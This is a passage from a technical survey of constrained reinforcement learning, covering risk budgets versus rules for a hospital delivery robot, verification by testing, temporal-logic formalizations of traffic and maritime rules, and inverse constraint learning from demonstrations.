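All four schemes have an average cost of 0.05 and an average reward of 7, so they are equally good in the constrained MDP. The second uses no randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* proves that, with a single constraint on a long-run average, a policy that rotates in this way is optimal.

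The last scheme meets the budget only because the initial draw counts as part of the average. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) defines the cost of a mixture this way. After the draw, the hospital's fleet either never breaks the rule or breaks it on one delivery in five, so its violation rate is not 0.05 in either case.

Permanently assigning five robots to the short route is more predictable than flipping a coin, and staff could learn which robots to watch. But the hospital would then knowingly operate five robots at four times the budget. If it inspected one of them, it would find that the robot exceeds the budget, although the fleet as a whole stays within it.

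### Is meeting the budget the same as keeping the rule?

The case for saying that it is can be set out in five steps:

1. No physical agent can guarantee that it will never break a rule such as the ward rule.
2. A rule cannot require more than an agent can do, so "never" can only require that the probability of a violation be low enough.
3. The hospital can state what is low enough as a number d.
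4. A policy with an expected cost of at most d keeps the probability of a violation at or below d.
5. Therefore, a policy that meets the budget keeps the rule.

The first step is hard to dispute. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, make the same point about systems such as chemical plants, where an agent generally cannot rule out every dangerous state, so they ask the user to set a tolerated risk. The long route has no risk only by assumption in the example. In a real hospital, a sensor would sometimes miss a spill there too.

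The second step justifies a risk budget only as large as the unavoidable risk. If the long route's true risk is 0.001, the rule cannot require a risk below 0.001, but it can still require a risk of at most 0.001. The unavoidable risk therefore does not justify a budget of 0.05, which is 50 times larger.

A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that nobody should have to minimise risk regardless of what else is lost, because that requirement would keep the self-driving car in its garage. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes the dilemma for absolute duties in general. A duty that prohibits only actions certain to violate it lets the robot take the short route every time, while a duty that prohibits any risk of violation keeps the robot on its charger. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) describes a common solution, which is to prohibit an action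 only when its probability of breaking the rule exceeds some limit.

But such a limit applies to each action, while a budget applies to the average over many actions. With a limit of 0.05 per trip, the robot is never allowed to take the short route, because every trip on it has a risk of 0.2. The fourth step of the argument does not account for this difference. Once the robot has set out on the short route, the people in the ward face a risk of 0.2, even though the coin could have landed the other way.

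The defender could say that the action to judge is the whole procedure of flipping the coin and following the result, and that its risk is 0.05. This defense seems weak if the hospital can see the result of the flip and still send the robot the long way.

A limit on each action is not enough by itself, because small risks at each step can add up over a trip. The hospital therefore needs to limit both the total risk and the risk of each decision.

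*Absolutist AI* discusses a stricter version, in which the agent treats a small enough risk as zero. If the risk is too large to ignore, the agent must take the least risky option, no matter what it gives up. If the largest risk it may ignore is 0.05, the delivery robot would always take the long route and earn 6.

### Accidents and chosen risks

A second hospital might have only one route to the ward, with a risk of 0.05. Its robot would also break the rule about 50 times in 1,000 deliveries, so the two robots would have the same expected cost. No policy could prevent the second robot's violations, whereas each of the first robot's violations happened on a route with a known risk of 0.2 when a safe route was available.

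The designers can read both the 0.25 and the 0.2 from the linear program before the first delivery, so the distinction doesn't depend on whether a robot can have intentions. Over 1,000 episodes, the 250 short trips earn 4 extra units of reward each, or 1,000 in total, and lead to 50 wet entries. That is 20 units of reward per wet entry, which is also the value of the multiplier. The hospital has in effect traded violations for reward at that rate, so calling them accidents would be misleading.

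A hospital can calculate its avoidable cost by subtracting the lowest expected cost any policy could achieve from the expected cost of its own policy. The avoidable cost is 0.05 in the first hospital and 0 in the second. Neither the budget nor the usual training reports include this number.

The average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Suppose the 1,000 deliveries are split evenly among four wards, and the short route saves slightly more time to ward A, earning 4.1 extra reward there instead of 4. The best policy within a budget of 0.05 then takes the short route on every delivery to ward A and only on those. Violations occur on one in five deliveries to ward A and on none to the other wards.

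A separate budget for each ward keeps the risk from falling entirely on one ward, as it did under the pooled budget. Each ward then has a risk of 0.05, and the total reward falls from 7,025 to about 7,006, a reduction of less than 0.3%. Geibel and Wysotzki's version of the constraint offers similar protection because it limits the risk from the agent's particular starting state, which here would include the destination.

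### Allowance left over from lucky runs

A similar problem arises within a single task. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that cannot fully observe their state. In its example, a rover must drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A has the higher reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks cause damage with a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The budget for expected damage is 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

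If the sensor reports rocks, the probability that tunnel A is rocky rises to 0.8, and the expected cost of entering it is 8. The optimal policy sends the rover in anyway, because the expected cost is only 2 when the sensor reports no rocks. The two reports are equally likely, so the average is 5, which meets the budget. In half of all runs, the rover therefore enters tunnel A even though its expected cost exceeds the budget and a safe tunnel is open. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction.

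Banning random choices would not help, since this policy is already deterministic. If the rover replanned after the bad reading with the same budget of 5, it would choose tunnel B, which differs from the plan the designer approved.

Their remedy is to apply the budget at every point in the task. After any history, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must not exceed the budget:

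W(h) + γᵗ V_c(h) ≤ d

where h is the history up to step t, W is the expected discounted cost of the steps already taken and V_c is the expected cost from then on. The rover may then enter tunnel A after a good reading but not after a bad one. Costs can still exceed the budget in a particular run, but only because the rover was uncertain about the terrain. This comes close to the distinction between accidents and chosen risks.

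Under this constraint, the delivery robot must always take the long route, because the short one has an expected cost of 0.2. Ho and colleagues prove that if at least one policy meets the constraint, some deterministic policy is optimal, so there is no need to randomise.

### What a deterministic policy costs

A designer might keep the ordinary budget and require a deterministic policy. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) motivates this with the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and adds that deterministic policies are easier to predict and to coordinate with other agents.

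The delivery robot would lose 1 unit of reward. In larger problems, finding the best deterministic policy is hard because the agent can no longer take a risk only some of the time. Suppose a trip offers three optional shortcuts, a resetting monitor counts the violations, and the budget is 0.05.

| Shortcut | Expected violations | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| second | 0.025 | 2.5 |
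| third | 0.025 | 2.5 |

The first shortcut gives the most reward per unit of risk. A randomised policy that always takes it and takes the second on 80% of trips earns 5.3 extra. A deterministic policy that takes the first cannot take another without exceeding the risk limit, so it earns 3.3. The best deterministic policy skips the first and takes the other two, earning 5.0. With 50 shortcuts, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations that a deterministic policy could take.

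This is the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* proves that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size.

McMahan shows that an approximate solution takes polynomial time. The method turns the problem around and looks for the lowest cost among policies that earn at least a given reward. It adds to each state the reward that the agent still has to earn, and each action divides this demand among the possible next states. Rounding the demands to a grid keeps their number manageable. The policy it finds always meets the budget, and its reward is within ε of the best possible. The running time grows at most as

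H⁷S⁵A r³/ε³

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions and r the largest reward per step. For 30 steps, 100 states, five actions, r = 1 and ε = 1, this is about 10²¹, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest for now. McMahan also describes a faster version.

The method covers limits on expected cost and almost-sure limits, but only one constraint at a time. It excludes chance constraints, for which even approximation is provably intractable in general. It can still handle a limit on the probability of a single violation if an absorbing monitor turns that probability into an expected cost.

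With only one budget, another option takes less computation. *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how the best policy is then deterministic except in one state, where it mixes two actions. Fixing either action gives a deterministic policy, and the one with the lower cost always meets the budget, because the mixture's cost lies between theirs. Its reward may be much lower than the mixture's, as it is for the delivery robot.

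### Calculating the probability of a violation

The hospital has to find out how often the robot breaks the rule. If it knows the transition probabilities, it can calculate this exactly from the cost critic's recursion, with a single undiscounted cost of 1 when the monitor enters "violated". Averaging the recursion over the policy's actions gives one linear equation per product state, or 30,000 for a map with 10,000 states and a three-state monitor. The calculation can detect risks too small to find by testing, but any error in the transition probabilities carries over to the result.

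### Testing by running episodes

Without a model, the hospital has to run the robot and count violations. If the probability of a violation in each episode is p, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. When none occur, setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Budget | Episodes without a violation needed for 95% confidence |
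|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.005 | 598 |
| 0.0005 | 5,990 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

A policy that uses its whole budget nearly always fails this test. The robot with a violation probability of 0.05 gets through 59 episodes without a violation only about 5% of the time. Even a robot with a violation probability of 0.0025, half the hospital's budget of 0.005, passes its 598-episode test only 22% of the time.

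Longer tests can allow some violations. Six violations in 2,400 episodes give an upper bound of about 0.0049 on the violation rate, which is just low enough. Since the best policy for a budget usually uses all of it, the hospital should train with a smaller budget than the one it intends to verify.

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* uses Bayesian model checking. This method starts by treating all rates of compliance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates that probability distribution after each episode. After s episodes that satisfy the rule and v that violate it, the distribution is Beta(s + 1, v + 1). The confidence that the policy meets the required rate is the share of the distribution above that rate. Testing stops when the confidence that the policy meets the rate, or that it does not, reaches a chosen level.

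For a required rate of 0.95 and a confidence level of 95%, the policy passes after 58 episodes without a violation, almost the same number as in the table. If one episode has a violation, the policy needs 92 episodes in total. The method also uses the confidence during training, shifting the emphasis from reward to cost when confidence is low.

The stopping rule can wrongly reject a policy when the required compliance rate is strict. Suppose the hospital requires a rate of 0.995. Before any test, the starting assumption gives a probability of 0.995 that the robot's compliance rate is below this requirement. If the robot obeys the rule in the first episode, the probability falls only to 0.990, so the test would still stop and reject every policy after one delivery. Setting a minimum number of episodes avoids this.

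Checking after every episode also gives a bad policy several chances to pass. A policy just over the limit of 0.05 passes at the first check about 5% of the time, and it can still pass later if an early violation doesn't lead to its rejection.

### Testing the policy that will run

The hospital has to test the policy it will deploy, which may differ from the one it trained. Because the multiplier can cycle, the policy from the last round of training may be far from the average that met the budget. Engineers also often remove the randomness before deployment. If the budget were 0.15, the best policy would take the short route 75% of the time. Always taking the short route, because it is the more likely one, would raise the violation probability to 0.2.

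Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, analyse this step for continuous actions such as steering, where training adds random noise to a deterministic policy. Switching off the noise changes each expected cost by at most

Lσ√k

where σ is the size of the noise, k is the number of action dimensions, and L measures how sensitive the costs are to a change in the actions. Halving the noise halves the bound. The bound does not indicate whether the cost will rise or fall, and it requires costs that vary smoothly, so a robot that steers close to a forbidden area could have a large L.

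The test should also match the way the hospital will use the robots. If it draws one robot from a mixture and tests it for 1,000 deliveries, it will see no violations with probability 0.75 and about 200 otherwise. Each robot with a fixed route needs its own test, and so does each group of people who face a different risk. To show that each of the four wards is within a budget of 0.005, the hospital needs 598 deliveries without a violation in every ward, or 2,392 in total. It should count violations independently of the robot's own spill detector.

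## Traffic rules as costs for driving agents

Traffic rules are harder to turn into costs than the ward rule in the running example, where the hospital could decide what counts as a violation. Legislators wrote traffic rules for human drivers and left many details to the courts, so a designer has to settle those details before a monitor can emit a cost.

### From the road code to a formula

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic law, requires drivers to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead suddenly slows or stops, but it doesn't specify that distance in metres. The German road code also gives no figure, and requires enough distance that the driver can normally stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly.

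Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote formulas for this rule and eight others that apply on German motorways. They first restated each rule in plain language so that lawyers could check it. For the safe distance, the restatement includes a grace period: if another car cuts in and makes the gap too short, the driver has a fixed time t_c to restore it. The formula is

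□( same lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0, t_c](cut-in ∧ P ¬cut-in) → safe distance )

This formula is written in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL. O[0, t_c] means "at some point in the last t_c seconds" and P means "at the previous step", so the inner bracket is true at the step when a cut-in begins. The rule applies separately to every vehicle within sensor range.

The exception is part of the rule's condition and applies only when the other vehicle changes lanes. An agent that pulls in too close behind a car gets no grace period.

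The formula needs four labels for each vehicle, including "same lane" and "cut-in". "Same lane" is true if the two vehicles share any lane, even if one of them has only a wheel over the line. "Cut-in" is true if the other vehicle occupies more than one lane, including the agent's, and its position and heading are both towards the agent's lane.

### The distance in metres

The safe distance is the agent's stopping distance, minus the stopping distance of the vehicle ahead, plus the distance the agent covers before it reacts:

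d_safe = v²/(2b) − v_a²/(2b_a) + v t_d

Here v and b are the agent's speed and maximum braking deceleration, v_a and b_a are those of the vehicle ahead, and t_d is the reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues chose b = 10 m/s², b_a = 10.5 m/s² and t_d = 0.3 s. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9 = 11.1 m, though it changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumptions, with the agent at 30 m/s | Safe distance |
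|---|---|
| as above | 11.1 m |
| agent brakes at 8 m/s² | 22.4 m |
| reaction time of 1 s | 32.1 m |
| both changes | 43.4 m |
| as above, but the vehicle ahead travels at 25 m/s | 24.2 m |

All rows but the last describe the same traffic situation, so whether a 20 m gap obeys the rule depends on numbers that the law does not specify.

### The monitor and its cost

A monitor for this rule has to track whether the other vehicle was cutting in at the previous step and how long ago the last cut-in began. With steps of 0.1 s and a grace period of 3 s, that takes at most 64 states per vehicle. *SanDRA*, a system that checks a language model's driving decisions, obtains a finite automaton differently. According to *SanDRA* (2025), tools such as Spot can rewrite traffic rules from metric temporal logic into LTLf. The system checks decisions against these formulas because rules written into a prompt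 can be interpreted ambiguously.

The monitor can emit a cost of 1 at every step where the formula's condition holds and the gap is too short. The total cost then measures how long the agent follows too closely. This suits the rule better than a single cost per episode, since following too closely for a minute is worse than doing so for a second.

Suppose a car cuts in 6 m ahead while both vehicles travel at 30 m/s. If the agent immediately starts braking gently, at 1 m/s², the safe distance falls as the gap grows, and the agent meets the requirement after about 1.3 s. This response has a cost of 0 with a grace period of 3 s and a cost of 3 with a grace period of 1 s.

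### What the law leaves open

Maierhofer and colleagues had to choose many other thresholds. Braking harder than 2 m/s² with no vehicle ahead counts as abrupt. A vehicle impedes traffic if it travels at least 15 m/s below the speed it could reasonably drive. Congestion means at least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less. In congestion, drivers may pass vehicles to their left at a "slightly higher speed", which they set at up to 5.55 m/s (20 km/h) faster.

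Some choices are geometric rather than numerical. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid with a forbidden cell. "Stay out of the cell" can apply to the cube's centre or to its whole footprint, and either at separate time steps or along the whole path. These readings are all faithful to the rule, but they led to drastically different rates of compliance. Similarly, a rule against crossing a solid line on the road could apply to a car's centre or to its wheels.

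### How often people break the formalized rules

Running the formulas on recorded traffic is one way to check such choices. Maierhofer and colleagues did this with highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and evaluated more than 2,500 vehicles for several seconds each.

| Rule | Vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|
| safe distance | 37.1% |
| speed limit | 22.1% |
| no unnecessary braking | 5.1% |
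| no driving faster than traffic on the left | 0.8% |
| no impeding traffic | 0.2% |
| at least one rule | 63.4% |

No vehicle broke the rules on stopping, reversing or leaving room for emergency vehicles, but the situations those rules cover never arose. This shows that the formulas raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic, but it does not show that they would detect a violation.

The individual rates add up to 65.3%, only slightly more than the share of vehicles that broke at least one rule. At most about 1.8% of vehicles can therefore have broken two or more rules, so almost none were both speeding and following too closely.

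The 37% figure is striking because the formula is lenient towards human drivers, who need longer than 0.3 s to react. When both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, it accepts a gap of 0.37 s. Many of the violations probably come from drivers who close in on a slower vehicle before changing lanes, since the required distance more than doubles if the vehicle ahead is 5 m/s slower.

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, formalized five intersection rules, including rules for stop signs, traffic lights and right of way. Their stop-sign rule requires a vehicle to stand still (move at no more than 0.1 m/s) for 3 s within 1 m of the line. About 90% of vehicles at two recorded intersections complied, but most of the vehicles never faced a stop sign and so satisfied the rule automatically. More than 20% of those that did face one must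 therefore have broken the rule. Some rolled slowly past the line, and others stopped on it or just after it.

Almost all vehicles gave way correctly. The recordings had no traffic lights, so the researchers tested the traffic-light rule in a simulator with vehicles that behaved randomly. About 18% of these vehicles broke the rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. The researchers also wrote test scenarios by hand, because recorded traffic may never contain the situations that matter.

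### What this means for a budget of zero

Given these rates, ordinary driving is a poor source for a budget. A designer who set the budget at the human rate would allow the car to follow too closely in more than a third of clips lasting a few seconds. A zero budget may still be feasible for an automated car. One that reacts in 0.3 s can follow at 11 m, and Maierhofer and colleagues argue that its short reaction time lets it obey the rules without disrupting traffic.

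Other drivers can make a zero budget infeasible. If a car cuts in with a very small gap and keeps slowing down, the agent may be unable to restore the distance within 3 s without braking dangerously. If such events have positive probability, every policy for driving in traffic has a positive expected cost. The designer then needs either a wider exception or a budget just above the unavoidable rate.

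A zero budget also turns every threshold into an absolute limit. A car that stops 10 cm past the line breaks the stop-sign rule just as a car that drives straight through does. The agent therefore has to keep a margin from each threshold, and the choice of margin may matter more than the choice of budget.

### A driving agent with an explicit budget

Of the driving experiments here, the one by Zhang and colleagues is closest to a constrained MDP with a monitor. Besides the tests with coloured zones described in the section on multipliers, they trained agents in the driving simulator CARLA for 100,000 steps, with three training runs per method. The monitors covered several rules, including those on collisions, leaving the road and crossing lane markings, and the network received the automaton's state. Each rule had its own multiplier. One version had a cost limit of 0.02 and the other 0.1.

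| Agent | Limit | Final cost | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | none | | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
| PPO with a multiplier, no temporal rules | | 0.00 | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 |
| Emergency braking added to PPO | none | | 0.408 ± 0.058 | 0.010 ± 0.012 |
| Temporal rules, strict | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
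| Temporal rules, relaxed | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the strict version collided 45% less often than plain PPO. With three runs each and this much variation, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. The strict version also ended at more than 12 times its budget, and its multiplier, at 0.03, had hardly begun to enforce the limit. Two further versions, with limits of 0.001 and 0.05, also exceeded them.

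The collision counts are less favorable to the strict version. It had 154 collisions, close to the 164 that the researchers cite as a sign that one of their baselines drives recklessly, while plain PPO had 8.

The contribution of the temporal rules is also unclear. An agent with no temporal rules, whose only cost was for collisions, completed 0.269 of its route on average. This was slightly more than the best version with temporal rules, though the results varied far more between runs. Removing the collision rule from the full set left the collision rate at 0.159, about the same as with the rule.

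The monitors and multiplier updates added less than 1% to the training time in CARLA. A better reason to use monitors comes from the zone tests, where the agent with a multiplier but no monitor earned the highest reward and also incurred a cost of about 57 for breaking the temporal rules, which it could not track.

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) also uses an explicit limit on expected cost and a multiplier to improve a motion planner for automated driving.

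### Safe distance as a reward

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic rules in the reward and sets no cost budget. It trains the agent on the safe-distance formula, a simplified version of the rule against driving faster than traffic on the left, and a new rule that a car must be in the rightmost lane when it passes a no-overtaking sign. The reward is the formula's robustness, a number that is positive when the rule holds and grows with the margin. A 10 cm shortfall in distance therefore lowers the reward less than a 10 m shortfall, whereas a cost of 0 or 1 would treat them the same.

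The sign rule shows why an agent needs to anticipate violations. A planner that looks 2 s ahead may start to overtake a long lorry shortly before the sign and detect the problem too late to return to the right lane. Huang and colleagues trained a critic to predict future robustness, and a conventional planner used it to choose trajectories. They trained for 20,000 steps per rule on 100 highD scenarios, after adding the signs by hand.

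For a sign at 300 m, the baseline, which evaluates the rule directly, began to avoid the left lane about 50 m before the sign. The critic began about 70 m before it, and earlier for a car further to the left. At 25 m/s, the extra 20 m takes 0.8 s to drive. The results are learning curves and maps of the critic's values, with no violation rates, so they do not show how often the trained planner keeps the rules.

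### Ships on the open sea

Under the international collision regulations for ships, the COLREGS, one of two vessels must give way and the other must keep its course and speed. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, formalized these rules for two motor vessels. They left out larger groups because the rules can then conflict, requiring a ship to hold its course for one vessel and turn away for another.

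This formula also uses numerical thresholds. Once an encounter has lasted for a reaction time of 60 s, the vessel that must give way has to turn by at least 20° within 130 s of the rule taking effect, and the risk of collision must be gone at some point between 60 s and 200 s. Krasowski and Althoff also designed an emergency manoeuvre, but they could not prove that it satisfies the duty to minimise the risk of collision in an emergency, because the regulations don't define what that means.

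Their automaton has a state for each kind of encounter, one for emergencies and one for when no rule applies. It determines which actions comply, rather than emitting costs, and the agent can choose only from those actions. Blocking the other actions enforces a cost budget of zero without a multiplier. They compared this agent with one penalised only for collisions and another also penalised for breaking the regulations. All three were trained with PPO in ten runs of three million steps each, on 2,000 constructed encounters split into 70% for training and 30% for testing. The agent with blocked actions always complied with the formalized rules and never collided, while the other two frequently broke the rules and collided even after training.

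This is strong evidence for blocking where a good model exists, but weaker evidence against costs derived from temporal logic. The penalty in the second agent's reward depended on the other vessel's distance, direction and approach speed. It was not derived from the formulas and did not track whether the agent had turned in time. The guarantee also assumes perfect knowledge of the other vessel's current state.

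On the robot arm, Waldner and colleagues compared blocking violations with penalizing them. An agent that discarded plans predicted to break the law complied in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as an agent that ignored the law. Most of its failures came from errors in predicting the cube's position, and a safety margin raised compliance to 88.7%. An agent that instead incurred a fixed penalty per violation reached its goal far more often than it obeyed the law.

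### Rules that rarely apply

Ships seldom meet on a collision course, so an agent can satisfy "if you meet a vessel, give way" in nearly every episode without having learned to give way. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using an optimiser to control the other vessel at each training iteration. The optimiser searches for encounters in which the other vessel obeys its own rules but the current policy breaks the rule. It looks first for situations where the rule applies, then for violations. This made the agent, trained with PPO and no explicit budget, comply more consistently.

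A budget has the same weakness. If one voyage in 100 includes an encounter and the agent breaks the rule in every encounter, its expected cost is only 0.01 per voyage. The designer can instead limit violations per encounter, as with the missed calls to the cleaner.

### Crossing a solid line

Suppose a broken-down van blocks a car's lane, and the only way past is across a solid line. With a cost of 1 per crossing and a budget of zero, the car waits until someone removes the van. As with the pacifist merchant, a positive budget is hard to set because the right number of crossings depends on the street. If vans block the lane on 3% of trips, a budget of 0.01 lets the car pass on only a third of those trips. If vans block it on 1% of trips, a budget of 0.03 allows crossings on another 2% of trips, which the car can use to overtake slow cyclists.

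A fixed penalty again adapts better. If getting past the van is worth 100 to the car and overtaking a cyclist is worth 5, any penalty between 5 and 100 produces the intended behaviour on both streets. But those values may change if the passenger is in a hurry.

The safe-distance formula suggests a third option, which is to write the exception into the rule:

□( crosses solid line → lane blocked ∧ oncoming lane clear )

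Now a budget of zero is feasible on both streets. Many of the motorway rules already have this form, and under the marine rules a vessel's duty to hold its course similarly lapses in an emergency. The difficulty is now in defining the label. A queue at a red light also consists of stationary vehicles, so "lane blocked" has to exclude it, and the designer must decide how long a van has to stand still before it counts. If the threshold is too short, the car may overtake a van that has stopped to let a pedestrian cross.

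## Inferring a rule from demonstrations

Traffic rules are written down, but hospital porters may keep wet trolleys out of the ward only because a colleague once told them to. A designer then has no text to formalise, but can record how the porters work and infer the rule from their behaviour. This problem, called inverse constraint learning, usually starts from demonstrations, a known reward and a model or simulator of the environment. The learner must find a rule that explains why the demonstrators gave up reward.

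### What a demonstration reveals

Suppose a porter steers the delivery robot by hand and always takes the long route, which earns 6, although the short route earns 10. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard model of imperfect demonstrators, in which the probability of an episode ξ is

P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ))/Z

R(ξ) is the episode's total reward, β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks high-reward episodes, and Z is the sum of e^(βR) over all possible episodes. With β = 1 and no rule, the porter would take the long route with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.018. If a rule excludes the short route, the probability is 1. One trip on the long route is therefore about 56 times as likely under the rule as without it, and two trips are about 3,100 times as likely.

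All of this evidence comes from the 4 units of reward that the porter gives up. If the long route earned 14, one trip would be only 1.02 times as likely under the rule, and 100 trips together about six times as likely. A porter who always picked the best route would then give no evidence. Demonstrations therefore give little or no evidence of a rule that never makes the demonstrators give up reward, and a robot that learned from them may break the rule if doing so earns more in a new task.

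The learner also has to know the reward. If it does not know that the short route saves time, it can conclude that the porters prefer the long one. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits.

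The porters' trips show only that something on the short route is off limits. Both "no wet wheels in the ward" and "never use this corridor" would rule the route out. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) finds that inferred constraints typically forbid everything the expert did not do, and proposes using demonstrations of several tasks instead. If the porters take laundry down the same corridor, the rule cannot be a ban on using it.

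Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that the inferred constraint covers the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than those where it has already happened. The constraint therefore depends on how the robot can move. Suppose the corridor is too narrow for the robot to turn in, so a robot that drives through a spill can only go on into the ward. The learner then marks the whole stretch beyond the spill as forbidden. Most of that stretch is harmless for a smaller robot that can turn round and go back to the mat, so the same constraint would restrict the smaller robot unnecessarily.

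### Constraints on single states

Scobee and Sastry choose the constraint under which the demonstrations are most likely. A constraint removes episodes from the sum Z, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible without removing any demonstration.

Choosing constraints only by their fit to the demonstrations always favours banning everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this with a greedy search that adds one forbidden state, action or feature at a time and stops when the next one hardly improves the fit. After i additions, the search has removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best set of i constraints would remove, and this fraction is never less than 63%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another remedy, a penalty on the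 size of the constraint set.

In a grid of 81 cells with 100 simulated demonstrations, the search found constraints of all three kinds. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, but the simulated agent would not have made that move anyway because the goal lay to the right.

Sixteen volunteers were also recorded walking around an obstacle. The reward came from earlier recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The search located the obstacle, though it missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three clear cells. A hospital could estimate the reward similarly by recording porters in a building where the rule does not apply.

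*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the approach to larger problems. The learner alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) reduces the need for risky data, whereas an earlier offline method needed a second set of recordings from policies that might break the rule. The 2026 method learns a local model of the environment from safe demonstrations and uses it to generate nearby trajectories with higher reward. It treats these as violations because the demonstrator could have taken them but did not.

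None of these constraints can express the ward rule, because it depends on the order of events. Adding a monitor's state would solve this, but in this setting there is no monitor yet.

### Inverse logic-constraint learning

Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, search for the formula and train the policy in alternation. They treat the problem as a game, following Kim and colleagues. One player looks for a rule that the demonstrators obey and the robot's policies break, and the other looks for a policy that earns more reward under that rule. Each round has four steps:

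1. A genetic algorithm searches for a formula. Its labels are thresholds on sensor readings, such as "distance to the red region above θ", and the search sets each θ as well. It starts from simple formulas with one temporal operator and some random variations on them, then repeatedly swaps parts between the best formulas and inserts, replaces or deletes operators. A formula's score is the share of episodes from all policies so far that violate it, minus a penalty for length. If a single demonstration violates the formula, its basic score is zero.
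2. Software translates the winning formula into a finite automaton, and the agent receives the automaton's state along with its own.
3. The agent trains on these product states with a Lagrange multiplier. The cost of an episode combines a 0-or-1 verdict with the size of the violation.
4. The new policy's episodes join the pool against which the next search scores its formulas.

An episode's verdict is known only at its end, so Cho and colleagues spread the cost over all its steps. A step's cost is the average over the stored episodes that contain it. This gives the agent feedback at every step, but harmless steps also get a cost if they often occur in the same episodes as violations.

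The intended budget is zero, but training uses a budget slightly above zero because the multiplier could never fall with a budget of exactly zero. The training budget is small enough that one violation in a batch of sampled episodes exceeds it.

After four or five rounds, the method keeps the formula whose policy comes closest to the demonstrators' actions.

### Results on four rules

Cho and colleagues tested their method on two navigation rules, with 20 demonstrations each, and on two other tasks, wiping and inserting a peg into a shallow hole, with 100 demonstrations each. They compared it with three methods that learn constraints on single states or actions and two that imitate the demonstrators through a hierarchy of subtasks.

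Cho and colleagues' method had the lowest violation rate on every task in training, with rewards close to the demonstrators', but the rate was still 32.5% on the first navigation rule. In new environments, every baseline broke the rule in more than 85.9% of episodes, except for one imitation method on the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. Their method broke the rule in 63.3% of episodes on the peg task there, though most violations were slight. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to the multiplier, which lets the agent trade small violations for reward.

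The comparison shows that order matters in these tasks. It provides less evidence about the genetic search, because three of the five baselines cannot represent order.

The inferred formulas are more informative than the violation rates because readers can compare the formulas with the true rules. The last column counts only episodes that satisfy the inferred formula, so it measures how far the inferred rule differs from the true one and excludes errors in training the policy.

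| Task | True rule | A difference in the inferred formula | Episodes that break the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| navigation 1 | always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | demands nothing of an agent that starts at green | 1.3% |
| navigation 2 | visit red, then green, then blue | demands nothing more of an agent that starts at red | 18.5% |
| wiping | press on the surface only between two points | nests the operators differently | 0% |
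| peg insertion | keep the peg in contact with hole and gripper while tilting it in | adds an upper limit on the tilt | 11.2% |

For the second rule, the search returned

(◇blue U green) U red

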